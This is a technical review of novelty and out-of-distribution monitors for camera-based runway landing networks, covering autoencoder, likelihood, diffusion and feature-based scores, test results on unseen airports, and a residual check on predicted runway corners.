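A variational autoencoder, or VAE, makes position in the compressed space part of training. For each compressed number, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation *s*, and the decoder works from a random draw. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty for each number:

½(μ² + *s*² − ln *s*² − 1)

The penalty is zero at μ = 0 and *s* = 1, so training gathers the familiar images around zero. With *s* = 0.5, the penalty is 0.4 at μ = 0.5 and 4.8 at μ = 3. A monitor can use the reconstruction error alone or the whole loss, which also includes the penalty for images encoded far from zero. Denouden and colleagues acknowledge that VAEs improve on plain autoencoders but object that VAEs assume a particular distribution for the training data.

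*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-enabled Cyber-physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) uses such scores to test a sequence of frames. The test gives each frame a p-value, the share of calibration images with a score at least as high. It then combines the p-values into a number that keeps growing only if the p-values stay small. In a simple version, each frame multiplies the number by 0.5/√*p*. Five frames with *p* = 0.05 raise it from 1 to 56, whereas one such frame and four with *p* = 0.5 leave it at 0.56. However, successive frames of an approach are nearly alike, so five small p-values may be little more evidence than one.

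*Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes an alternative to the VAE, deep support vector data description, which trains a network to map the training images into a sphere and uses the distance from the sphere's centre as the score. This method doesn't reconstruct images, so it avoids the problem of fine detail. Cai and Koutsoukos tested both kinds of score in a driving simulator, on an emergency braking system and a steering network, and reported running times comparable to those of the networks being monitored.

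### Higher likelihood for the wrong images

Other generative models estimate the probability density *p*(*x*) of an image, and the natural novelty score is −log *p*(*x*). Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this score can fail badly. Models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to those photographs. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, cite later work that attributes this to the models' reliance on background statistics and other simple features. Smooth desert may therefore get a high likelihood for much the same reason that it gets a low squared error.

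Part of the trouble is that an image can have the highest probability density and still almost never occur. Suppose an image has 1,000 independent Gaussian pixels, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The most probable image has 0 everywhere, but the squared distance of a random image from that point is about 1,000, give or take 45, so a flat image practically never occurs. Typicality tests therefore reject images whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. They would catch the desert if its likelihood were higher than that of nearly all training images, but not if it fell within the training images' usual range.

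Serrà and colleagues (2019) correct for complexity more directly, by taking −log₂ *p*(*x*), the number of bits the model needs to encode the image, and subtracting the image's size after ordinary lossless compression. Suppose the model needs 4.0 bits per pixel for the familiar wood and 2.5 for the desert, while the compressor needs 5.0 and 2.4. The uncorrected score ranks the wood as more novel. The corrected scores are −1.0 for the wood and 0.1 for the desert, so the desert now ranks as more novel. This happens because the model has learned about woods in a way that a general compressor has not, but has learned nothing comparable about deserts.

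Ren and colleagues (2019) compare an image's likelihood under the generative model with its likelihood under a second model, which they train on randomly altered images so that it captures mainly the background. This helps when the background is a distraction, but at a new airport the background may be most of what has changed, so the correction could cancel the signal the monitor relies on.

### Diffusion models and naming the shift

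A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To test a new image *x*, software adds random noise ε in a chosen proportion,

*xₜ* = √α *x* + √(1 − α) ε

and the model estimates the clean image. When α is close to 1, most of the image survives and the result depends mainly on fine texture. When α is small, only the broad layout survives, and the model has to fill in the rest from what it learned in training. A model trained on wooded airports might then put trees on the sand. Another variant masks part of the image and measures how well the model fills the gap.

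Jaziri and colleagues argue that a single score can't reveal what kind of shift has occurred. They prove that, for almost any score, at least two distributions differ from the training distribution and from each other but produce the same distribution of scores. The proof constructs these distributions mathematically and doesn't establish that real airports behave this way. In practice, though, fog and a desert could both produce a score of 40.

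DISC uses many measurements of reconstruction error instead of one. At each of 10 or 20 noise levels, it compares the noisy and denoised images by squared error, structural similarity, a perceptual distance from another network, and measures of texture and frequency. An isolation forest converts these measurements into a novelty score based on how few random splits separate the image from the rest. A small classifier can use the same measurements to identify the kind of shift.

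On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the average AUROC over eight kinds of shift was 0.73, against 0.65 for the best existing score. The individual statistics varied widely:

| Shift from ImageNet | AUROC, squared error | AUROC, texture | AUROC, DISC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 0.983 | 0.638 | 0.939 |
| Black patch over the image | 0.482 | 0.898 | 0.767 |
| Photographs from CIFAR-10 | 0.558 | 0.956 | 0.801 |
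| Artificial corruptions | 0.530 | 0.555 | 0.557 |
| Mirror images | 0.505 | 0.494 | 0.507 |

No single statistic did well on all of the first three shifts, which supports using several. DISC's score on artificial corruptions was close to chance, which is a poor sign for a monitor that also has to detect fog or blur.

The classifier's task was to say which of several unfamiliar sets an image came from. The table gives its accuracy with different inputs.

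| Input to the classifier | CIFAR-10 as familiar data | ImageNet as familiar data |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 49.6% | 19.0% |
| Ten existing scores together | 70.8% | 33.7% |
| DISC | 71.3% | 62.0% |

The unfamiliar sets for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, were adversarial images, mirror images, images with a black patch, butterflies and handwritten digits. Adding DISC to the ten older scores brought almost no gain on CIFAR-10 but a large gain on ImageNet. At plain detection on CIFAR-10, DISC was slightly worse than the Mahalanobis distance, with an AUROC of 0.826 against 0.842.

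The classifier needs labelled examples of every kind of shift. For landing, engineers could generate foggy and blurred images and take the "new place" examples from airports left out of the autoencoder's or diffusion model's training. The "new place" label would then have to cover airports as different as those in deserts and those on reclaimed islands. In Jaziri and colleagues' tests, each label stood for one dataset or one type of alteration, so a classifier could succeed by recognising where the images came from. Engineers could check for this using LARD 2.0, which has five rendering tools, by comparing new and familiar airports rendered with the same tool.

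### Runway images and running time

The experiments above used roads, hallways, digits and everyday photographs. Dario and colleagues cite work on detecting unusual images with autoencoders, including that of Denouden and of Cai and Koutsoukos, but their runway experiment used the four simple image statistics instead. It is therefore still an open question how well reconstruction error separates one airport from another.

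An autoencoder needs one pass per image, and Chen and her co-authors' version had hidden layers of only 64, 16 and 64 units. Diffusion is much slower. Jaziri and colleagues give no timings but compare DISC's computing demands to those of ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. The Daedalean camera takes six pictures a second, so using 20 noise levels would leave about 8 milliseconds for each denoising pass and its comparisons. Jaziri and colleagues' images were only 32 or 64 pixels wide, and larger ones would take longer.

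Engineers could run a simple first test on LARD by training an autoencoder on its training airports, ranking images of its test airports by reconstruction error, and comparing that ranking with one based only on compressed file size. If the two rankings largely agreed, the autoencoder would be measuring image complexity, and an unfamiliar desert airport would be accepted as familiar because its images are simple.

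## Detecting a new airport compared with detecting weather or sensor faults

The most direct evidence on whether a monitor can detect a new airport comes from Dario and colleagues. They tested three monitors on one landing network: a check on the approach cone, a check on four image statistics, and a box monitor on the network's last-layer values. Every test image showed an unseen runway. They used the images as rendered, then with artificial fog, blur, noise or excess brightness.

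The image-statistics monitor rejected about 19% of the clean images, 95% of the images with the heaviest fog, and all of the images with the heaviest noise. It responded far more strongly to degraded images than to new runways, and the experiment cannot show whether it responded to the new runways at all.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

For each image, the network is right or wrong and the monitor accepts or rejects. Dario and colleagues use three measures, each a share of all the test images:

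- Safety gain is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor rejects the image.
- Residual hazard is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor accepts the image.
- Availability cost is the share on which the network is right and the monitor rejects the image.

Safety gain plus residual hazard equals the network's error rate. Safety gain plus availability cost equals the rejection rate, which counts all rejections, whether or not the network was wrong. For the ten invented images in the first section, a threshold of 0.50 gives a safety gain of 0.1, a residual hazard of 0.1 and an availability cost of 0.4, so the monitor rejects half the images.

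### Clean images of new runways

The network was trained on 6,410 images of 22 runways. It made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 synthetic test images, which showed 79 other runways. The last column below is the sum of safety gain and availability cost.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% |
| Cone | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 20.5% |
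| Image statistics | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.1% |
| Box | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 10.6% |
| Cone and image statistics | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 34.9% |
| Cone and box | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27.7% |
| Image statistics and box | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 27.3% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 40.8% |

On clean images, the image-statistics monitor did hardly better than chance at finding errors. It rejected 19.1% of the images and achieved an average safety gain of 0.041, while rejecting the same share at random would give 0.039. The box monitor did better, with a gain of 0.040 compared with 0.021 for random rejection at its rate.

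The safety gain from combining monitors is nearly the sum of their individual gains, which Dario and colleagues take as a sign that the monitors complement each other. Three independent monitors with the same individual rates would together catch about 51% of the errors, and these three caught 48%. These three also rejected 39% of the images that the network got right. Among the images that all three accepted, the network was wrong on 17.7%, compared with 20.2% without any monitor. The researchers conclude that availability is still too low for a safety-critical system.

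### The same runways with fog, blur and noise

Dario and colleagues then applied five corruptions to every test image, each at three severities. The position data stayed the same, so the corruptions could not affect the cone check. The table gives rates for light, medium and heavy corruption, in that order.

| Corruption | Network wrong | Image statistics reject | Box monitor rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
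| None | 20% | 19% | 11% |
| Brightness | 28%, 45%, 61% | 81%, 98%, 100% | 15%, 22%, 30% |
| Defocus blur | 25%, 42%, 62% | 34%, 100%, 100% | 14%, 21%, 28% |
| Fog | 24%, 26%, 29% | 40%, 79%, 95% | 13%, 14%, 17% |
| Frosted blur | 27%, 39%, 41% | 20%, 19%, 72% | 14%, 17%, 19% |
| Gaussian noise | 32%, 60%, 82% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 15%, 18%, 13% |

Frosted blur, which resembles a view through frosted glass, is an exception to the pattern. At medium severity it nearly doubled the network's error rate, but the image-statistics monitor rejected no more blurred images than clean ones. A change to the images can therefore increase the network's errors without shifting any of the four statistics.

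Fog caused the opposite problem. The heaviest fog raised the network's error rate only from 20% to 29%, but the monitor rejected almost every image, and the network was right on 70% of the rejected images.

The box monitor hardly responded to noise. At the highest severity, it caught 6% of the network's errors, compared with 20% on clean images. This is probably because the network often found no runway in the noisy images, so the monitor had no detection to examine.

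### How much of the 19% comes from the place

The 19% rejection rate has no control, because the researchers tested no further images of the 22 training runways, so the monitor's rejection rate on familiar runways is unknown. Limits set at the 1% quantile would by themselves reject up to 8% of images like the training ones. The remaining rejections could come from the new airports or from some other difference between LARD's training and test images.

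One such difference is that the test set includes images from outside the approach cone, whereas the researchers had removed these from the training set. This difference matters little. The cone check alone rejected 20.5% of the images, and adding the image statistics raised that to 34.9%, so the image statistics rejected 18% of the images inside the cone.

The pooled figure also doesn't show how the rejections were spread over the 79 runways, which had an average of 28 images each. A rate of 19% could mean that the monitor rejected every image of 15 runways, which would be excellent if those were the 15 that looked least like the training set. It could also mean that the monitor rejected about a fifth of the images of every runway, which would be useless as a sign of an unfamiliar airport.

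Many of the 79 runways may look much like the training ones, so a low rate is not in itself a failure. The monitor is also very simple, so its results are weak evidence of what a better one could do.

### What other aviation tests changed

Most other tests in aviation concern weather, lighting or faults. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) tested a monitor on a simulated aircraft that taxied using a camera, once as night fell and once with the camera knocked out of alignment. The monitor raised an alert after an average of 13 to 17 time steps at nightfall and 19 to 25 with the misaligned camera, and it raised no alerts when conditions stayed the same. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) trained a taxiing network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then tested it in bad weather and darkness.

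*Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) comes closest to testing the effect of a new airport. Its failure detector was trained on images from simulated taxiing on three runways, at 9 am and 9 pm, under clear and overcast skies. Each image was labeled by whether the aircraft would eventually leave the runway from that starting point. The tests used the same three airports at 5 pm, and two new airports, San Francisco and Newark, under both clear and overcast skies.

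| Test | What changed | Did it isolate place? |
|---|---|---|
| Dario and colleagues | Fog, blur, brightness, noise | No, every runway was unseen |
| Balduzzi and colleagues | Crops with and without a runway | No |
| Sharma and colleagues | Weather and time of day | No, same airport |
| Torens and colleagues | Tape over the lens | No, same airfield |
| *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* | Nightfall, camera angle | No |
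| *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* | Bad weather, darkness | No |
| Valentin and colleagues | Faulty network outputs | No |
| *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* | Airport, clouds, time of day | Partly |

The last test varies the airport and the clouds separately, but its detector looks for failures. An alarm at Newark counts as correct only if the aircraft would have left the runway there, so the scores don't measure whether the detector recognised a new airport.

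So none of these tests measures how much a change of airport alone raises a novelty score. Pooling several kinds of shift in one test set would not help, because Jaziri and colleagues found that scores for different kinds of shift overlap heavily.

### Satellite images from new regions

Satellite imagery could provide better evidence, since researchers know where each picture was taken. The best-known candidate is fMoW, a collection of satellite images of buildings and land use that forms part of WILDS, a group of benchmarks for real-world shifts. However, *Contextual Vision Transformers for Robust Representation Learning* (2023) describes the standard split as one by year, in which models train on images from 2002 to 2013 and are tested on images from 2016 to 2018. Region is used only to find where accuracy is worst.

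In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) split the 62 categories of fMoW in half and tested whether detectors could find images from the unknown half. The AUROCs were only 0.51 to 0.56, so these near-chance results concern new categories. They also used iWildCam, a set of wildlife camera photographs in which the place does change. The benchmark counted a known species at a new camera as familiar, so a detector that responded to the new place would have scored worse.

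Ekim and colleagues tested their method, TARDIS, on new regions. It trains a classifier on unlabelled images from elsewhere. The table shows how well the classifier separated the two places in each pair.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | Eastern Europe | 0.89 |
| Wildfire in Santa Rosa, California | Woolsey wildfire, California | 0.93 |
| Hurricane Matthew | Earthquake in Mexico | 0.94 |
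| Hurricane Matthew | Flooding in Nepal | 0.98 |
| Flooding in Nepal | Flooding in the American Midwest | 1.00 |

The European test best isolates the effect of location, because all its images come from the same satellite programme and show the same ten kinds of land. In the disaster tests, the date and the kind of damage often changed along with the place. In the European test, at a threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly, TARDIS misclassified 37% of the other.

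TARDIS also has the advantage of training on images from the new region, which a monitor would not have on a first visit. Detectors without those images still performed fairly well. Over seven shifts, six of them between places, the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.88 and a method based on neuron activation patterns averaged 0.95. TARDIS's reported average in the same comparison is 0.98, but its seven individual results average only 0.95, so the ranking may not be reliable.

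A larger trial suggests that TARDIS responds to how a place looks as well as to whether it is new. Ekim and colleagues applied it to a network that outlines farm fields, using 1,200 random patches of land worldwide. TARDIS marked deserts and polar regions as unfamiliar more often than other land, probably because the network had learned from moderately moist farmland. An airport monitor should likewise mark airports as unfamiliar more often when they look different from those in the training data.

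Detection was much weaker on other aerial images. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained a classifier on one collection of aerial scenes and tested it on another with the same categories. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. Six detectors that score one image at a time reached AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.77. At a threshold that correctly classified 95% of one group, they misclassified 83% to 88% of the other. The collections differ in geography and in how their images were acquired, and Almansour and Tonguz note that their design does not isolate one cause.

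These figures are probably optimistic for a monitor that uses the landing network's own features, because a network that classifies land must keep information about terrain. They are a better guide to what a general vision model could do with the whole frame.

### Driving in new cities

The driving tests by Keser and colleagues include both new places and bad weather, and the order is reversed. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones, for three of their general vision models scored with Gaussian mixtures.

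| Images | CLIP (ViT-B/16) | DINOv2 (ViT-L/14) | Grounding DINO (Swin-B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian streets | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Dense artificial fog | 18% | 84% | 17% |
| Real fog | 7% | 69% | 16% |
| Night | 34% | 48% | 10% |
| Rain | 27% | 83% | 60% |
| Snow | 5% | 62% | 24% |

DINOv2 missed most of the rain and fog but none of the Indian streets, so weather is not always easier to detect than place. However, the Indian images differ from the German ones in more than place, and Keser and colleagues expected such a combined change to be easier to detect. The result shows that general features can reveal a very different environment, but two airports in neighbouring countries, photographed by the same aircraft, would be harder to tell apart.

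Other driving studies better separate the effect of location from other changes, but they measure the network's errors instead of a monitor's alarms. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), a network trained only on Boston data drove in three Singapore districts, with no artificial corruption. Its collision rate rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. Traffic in Singapore keeps to the left, so the side of the road changed along with the scenery.

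Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, measured the effect more cleanly. In NAVSIMv1, the standard benchmark for networks that drive from sensor data, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They created a second split with almost no such overlap, trained each network once on each split, and compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. Only the version trained on the original split could have seen the same places on another drive.

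Three networks that use sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower on a 100-point scale when the place was new. For one of them, DiffusionDrive, the gap was 6.9 points at spots that an original training drive had passed and 0.7 points elsewhere. A fourth network, which receives only the car's own motion and so cannot recognise a place, scored 1.5 points lower. The images were identical for both versions, so neither weather nor camera can explain the difference.

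This result is a reason for caution about the landing network and a model for a better test, but it does not show that a monitor would have noticed the new places.

### Why a new airport can be harder to detect

Noise and blur alter almost every pixel in the same way, so they change statistics of the whole image. One example is the edge measure that Torens and colleagues use. A common form of the Laplace filter multiplies a pixel's brightness by 4 and subtracts its four neighbours. If camera noise has a standard deviation of σ, the filter's output in a flat area has a variance of 16σ² + 4σ² = 20σ², or a standard deviation of about 4.5σ. If σ is 10 grey levels, the output's standard deviation is about 45, and more than a quarter of the pixels in a perfectly smooth sky would reach the limit of 25 and count as edges, where normally none would.

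Unlike weather or a sensor fault, a new airport rearranges things that the training images already contain, such as grass, water, tarmac and white paint. The sky may also be the same. Often the combination is unfamiliar, such as a runway with water on three sides.

Detectors that work on features also tend to respond more to a changed look than to changed content. For *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) collected 31,807 photographs of 637 kinds of object that a classifier had not learned, in the same style as its training images. They compared these with images of familiar objects in an unfamiliar style, using a separate model to measure each image's distance from its nearest training image so that they could compare groups at equal distances. Recent detectors responded more strongly to the unfamiliar style than to the unfamiliar objects.

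In another example, they enlarged a picture of an ostrich. The classifier's answer stayed the same, but the picture's rank on two detectors' scores moved 38% and 40% towards unfamiliar. The runway also grows in the image during an approach, so the change of viewpoint may hide a smaller change due to the airport. Since a new airport is neither purely a new style nor a new kind of object, these experiments apply to it only by analogy.

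Training adds a further difficulty for feature monitors, since it gives the landing network no reason to keep information about the surroundings.

But training does not always remove that information. When the driving networks that Poh and colleagues tested were at places they had passed before, they drew roads that no camera could see. Two networks still had the performance gap after the researchers removed the training task that rewarded map drawing. A landing network trained on 22 runways might memorise places too. That would make it less reliable at new airports, but its features would also contain information about place that a monitor could use.

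### The argument that OOD detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the problem is more fundamental than poor scores or unsuitable test data. A feature monitor measures whether an image produces unusual features, and an uncertainty monitor measures whether the network's answer is uncertain. Neither measures whether the image comes from a different distribution, and training a network only on familiar data does not require it to learn the difference.

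They identify two ways in which feature distances fail. First, the features of familiar and unfamiliar images may overlap. They trained a small network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to distinguish dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537.

To measure this limit in larger networks, they trained a simple "oracle" classifier on labelled features from familiar and unfamiliar images. Even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups on difficult test sets. They treat the remaining error as irreducible for any monitor that uses those features.

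The second failure occurs when the features do contain the difference, but only in a few directions out of hundreds, and distance in the other directions adds noise. Using the unfamiliar images to pick the most useful directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. The best directions for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others, so engineers cannot choose them without knowing which unfamiliar images the network will receive.

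Uncertainty is an unreliable sign of unfamiliarity for a different reason. A network can be uncertain about a familiar image because it is ambiguous, and it can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar one. Li and colleagues also examined ensembles, larger models, more training data and methods that combine features with confidence, and found that none of these removes the mismatch between what a detector measures and whether an image is unfamiliar.

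Most of the experiments concern new kinds of object, but the argument applies well to airports. The features that distinguish a desert airfield from the training airports may not distinguish one on reclaimed land. To run the oracle test on a landing network, engineers could train a simple classifier to separate the network's features at some desert airports from its features at the training airports, then test the classifier on other desert airports. If it fails, a distance computed from the same features is unlikely to work either.

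The best reply is to take the features from a general vision model, as Keser and colleagues did. This largely answers the first objection, because such a model is not trained to discard the surroundings, but it leaves the second, because engineers still have to decide which feature directions matter. As a result, with DINOv2, the same monitor rejected every Indian street image but accepted 83% of the rainy images.

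TARDIS partly answers the second objection, because unlabelled images from new places show which directions distinguish those places. An operator would need recordings from unfamiliar airports before the monitor could protect flights to similar ones.

### A test that would separate the causes

A test would have to vary the airport and the image quality independently. Dario and colleagues measured only the bottom row of this table, the rejection rates for the image-statistics monitor.

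| | Clean images | Heaviest fog |
|---|---|---|
| Seen airports | not measured | not measured |
| Unseen airports | 19% | 95% |

If the monitor rejected 17% of clean images from seen airports, new airports would account for only 2 percentage points of the rejection rate, compared with 15 if it rejected 4%. The second column would show whether fog hides the effect of a new airport or adds to it.

Test images of seen airports must come from landing approaches not used in training, because otherwise a monitor could be responding to new images rather than new airports. Engineers could also adopt the design of Poh and colleagues by dividing the airports into two groups, training one landing network and its monitor on each group, and testing both monitors on the same images. Every airport would then be seen for one monitor and unseen for the other, so an unusually bright or cluttered airport could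 not distort the comparison.

The poses must also match across airports. Rendering tools can produce images of every airport from the same list of distances, angles and attitudes, and engineers can then add the same fog or noise to each image. To check the matching, they could add a dummy monitor that receives only the pose, which would serve the same purpose as Poh and colleagues' network that receives only the car's motion. The monitor should reject seen and unseen airports at the same rate, and any difference would reveal a flaw in the matching.

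LARD 2.0 would suit this test because it covers around 260 airports and engineers could repeat the comparison within each of its five rendering tools. Bougacha and colleagues point to the Runway Landing Dataset for more realistic weather. It comes mainly from the X-Plane simulator and contains full landings in varied conditions.

An unseen airport may still look familiar, so people who don't know the monitor's scores should also rate how much each one differs from the training images. A useful monitor would give high scores to airports they rate as very different, such as one on reclaimed land, and low scores to those they rate as similar, such as one among mown fields.

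Finally, the analysis should treat each airport as one observation, because images of the same airport resemble each other. Poh and colleagues handled a similar problem by resampling whole drives instead of single scenes. For a rejection rate of 19%, treating 2,212 images as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 2 percentage points either way. If the monitor tends to accept or reject all the images of a runway together, the margin is about 9 points with the 79 runways and would be about 5 with 260 airports.

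## Novelty, error and checks on the network's answer

A monitor that recognises every unfamiliar airport could still let through wrong answers at familiar ones, and it would reject every right answer the landing network gave at unfamiliar ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, therefore argue that engineers should judge monitors by the errors they catch. Balduzzi and colleagues are instead concerned that nobody can guarantee the network's performance outside the conditions its developers prepared for, even if its answer happens to be right.

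### A perfect novelty monitor

A perfect error monitor rejects exactly the images outside the model scope, so the images it rejects change whenever engineers retrain the network. A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor depends only on the training distribution, so it would reject the same airports whether the network handled them well or badly.

Suppose a share *u* of all images is unfamiliar, and the network is wrong on a share *a* of the unfamiliar images and a share *b* of the familiar ones. If a monitor rejects exactly the unfamiliar images, its scores as an error detector are

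precision = *a*

recall = *ua* / (*ua* + (1 − *u*)*b*)

With *u* = 0.1, *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.05, the monitor's precision is 0.40 and its recall is 0.47, so six in ten of its alarms reject a correct answer and it misses more than half of the errors. In the runway test by Dario and colleagues, the network was wrong on 20% of clean images of unseen runways, so an alarm that detected unseen runways perfectly would have rejected four correct answers for every wrong one.

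Guérin and colleagues measured the effect on image classifiers. They paired each of three familiar collections of small pictures with nine unfamiliar sets and tested two networks, which gave 54 cases. They knew where every picture came from, so they could simulate a perfect OOD monitor. When the unfamiliar pictures showed new kinds of object, the monitor's median recall for the networks' errors was below 0.93, so in most cases it missed more than 7% of them. It did worse on pictures that they had brightened, blurred, pixelated or altered to deceive the network, and many of the answers it rejected there were correct.

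The results on altered pictures are the better guide to unfamiliar airports, because an altered picture still has a correct answer, as a picture of a new runway does. The figures won't apply to an airline's routes, because recall depends on the share of unfamiliar images, which would be different there.

Guérin and colleagues also object that the training distribution has no clear boundary. When they brightened pictures in three steps, one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, and no step marks the point where the pictures become out-of-distribution (OOD). They consider a definition that avoids this problem, in which a set of images is OOD if the network's accuracy on it is below a chosen limit. The definition can't be applied to a single picture, but it suits airports because the images of one airport form a natural set. Developers would need labelled images of an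 airport to apply it.

The choice of goal also affects which monitor looks best. When Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, the box monitor from *Outside the Box* stood out for the share of errors it caught, but not for the share of unfamiliar pictures. Leaving misclassified training pictures out of the boxes raised its average recall from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at 0.68. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) likewise judges monitors by how well they catch errors, noting that training data often contains pictures the network gets wrong.

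### The case for rejecting right answers

Balduzzi and colleagues write that a network "could possibly have any behavior" outside its operating space. They would rather the system report that it cannot guarantee its performance than give an untrustworthy answer.

An error rate measured on test images predicts the error rate in service only if the test images and the images seen in service come from the same population. Suppose developers have shown that a landing network is wrong on at most 1 image in 1,000 at airports like those they tested, which included no desert airports. At a desert airport, it might be wrong on 1 image in 1,000 or on 400, and the developers can't tell which from the test results. Even a right answer there doesn't help the crew much, because they can't tell from the network alone that it is right.

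Balduzzi and colleagues found that their data still needed desert backgrounds and runways wider than 50 m. A novelty alarm at a wide desert runway would correctly signal this gap, whether or not the network's answer was right.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a false alarm. Guérin and colleagues count any rejection of a correct answer, because it makes the system less available. On the other view, rejecting a correct answer is justified if no test supports it. Error counts cannot completely replace novelty, because engineers can count errors only on labelled images, and a test set without desert airports will show no errors on them. Guérin and colleagues partly accept this and recommend including OOD images when testing error detection.

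### Results at unseen runways

The Florida flights of 2021 support Guérin and colleagues' argument. The system gave useful guidance on five approaches to Vero Beach. On the other two, where the parallel runway came into view first, its uncertainty became very high and it gave no guidance. An alarm for an unseen airport would therefore have interrupted the five useful approaches without preventing any wrong guidance.

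However, Vero Beach probably resembled some of the training data, which included 31 approaches to other airports on the same stretch of Florida coast. The flights tested an unseen airport, but they provide little evidence about airports in a desert or on reclaimed land.

The validation images give more support to the other side. The runway extractor is the network that estimates the runway's geometry. Its errors centred on zero on the training images, but on an unseen runway they were more spread out and their medians were offset. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the network had memorised some aspects of the training runways, and proposed more varied data, a simpler network or stronger artificial variation of the training images.

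An offset is worse than a wider spread because the navigation filter averages successive estimates. Averaging 25 independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 pixel reduces the standard deviation to 0.2 pixels but leaves a 1-pixel offset unchanged. Errors at the unseen runway were also higher for the left-right angle, one of the six geometric parameters, and the calculated pose is fairly sensitive to that angle.

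Balduzzi and colleagues left one runway with biased errors out of their error analysis, saying it would have skewed later results by adding a vertical offset to the glide path. They thought the most likely cause of the bias was a lack of training data. Their table of error bounds, which omits that runway, illustrates what a million test images could establish. It gives a range for the average error in each parameter, and the chance that any range is wrong is at most one in ten million. That probability assumes that future images resemble those in the test, which rules out runways like the one they omitted.

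In a further experiment, Balduzzi and colleagues blurred parts of the image at three airfields and measured how the estimated pose changed. In almost all cases, blurring the runway increased the error much more than blurring the background. But at Buochs in Switzerland, the network relied more on the surroundings as the runway came closer. If the memorised details are mostly on the runway, as most of these results suggest, a novelty score for the whole frame is a poor guide to these errors.

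Results on a larger set of runways are similarly mixed. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) report a median corner error of 1.3 pixels on LARD 2.0's training images and 1.9 on its test images. The mean rose much more, from 1.6 to 4.4 pixels. If they kept the dataset's own split, the network had seen none of the test airports in training, so its answers at unfamiliar airports were typically nearly as accurate, but a minority were far worse. They attribute the large errors mainly to runways that were hidden or partly outside the frame, which can happen at any airport.

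### Looking for the features an answer needs

The same paper proposes a monitor that checks whether the network has found the features its answers normally depend on. The network divides the runway crop into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. An algorithm rewrites each description as a combination of at most eight patterns from a dictionary of 512. The researchers classify a pattern as "content" if it is about equally common in images from four rendering sources, and as "style" otherwise. Content patterns accounted for 82% of the weight behind the corner predictions.

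A simple classifier then used the presence or absence of 34 patterns to decide whether a crop was usable. It separated crops containing the runway from crops that missed all four corners with an AUROC of 0.96. Like the Daedalean test of its ensemble score, this shows that the monitor can detect when the runway is missing, but not whether it can detect network errors caused by an unfamiliar runway.

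The division into content and style has a weakness here because LARD 2.0 includes the same airports in all four rendering sources. A pattern that responds to desert could be equally common in each source and therefore count as content.

### Testing the corners against the runway

Another kind of monitor tests the network's answer itself. The runway's dimensions are in the database, so the predicted corners should form a shape that a camera could see. In 2025, Valentin and colleagues adapted receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) from satellite navigation for this check. A receiver with more satellite signals than it needs can test whether they agree on one position. Similarly, four runway corners supply eight coordinates, more than are needed to solve for the six unknowns of the pose.

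1. The network predicts each corner's horizontal and vertical position, with a standard deviation for each.
2. Software finds the pose that best explains the predictions. It minimises the sum of squared differences between the predicted corners and the database corners projected into the image, after dividing each difference by its standard deviation.
3. The differences that remain at the best pose are the residuals.
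4. Software divides each residual by its standard deviation, squares the results and adds them to obtain a statistic *s*.
5. The monitor rejects the answer if *s* is above a limit.

If the errors are independent and Gaussian, with the predicted standard deviations, *s* follows a chi-squared distribution with 8 − 6 = 2 degrees of freedom. The chance of exceeding *s* is then *e*^(−*s*/2), so a limit of 9.21 rejects 1% of answers whose errors meet these assumptions. The printed algorithm rejects an answer when the chi-squared density exceeds the threshold, which would reject the best fits, but the accompanying text describes the test correctly.

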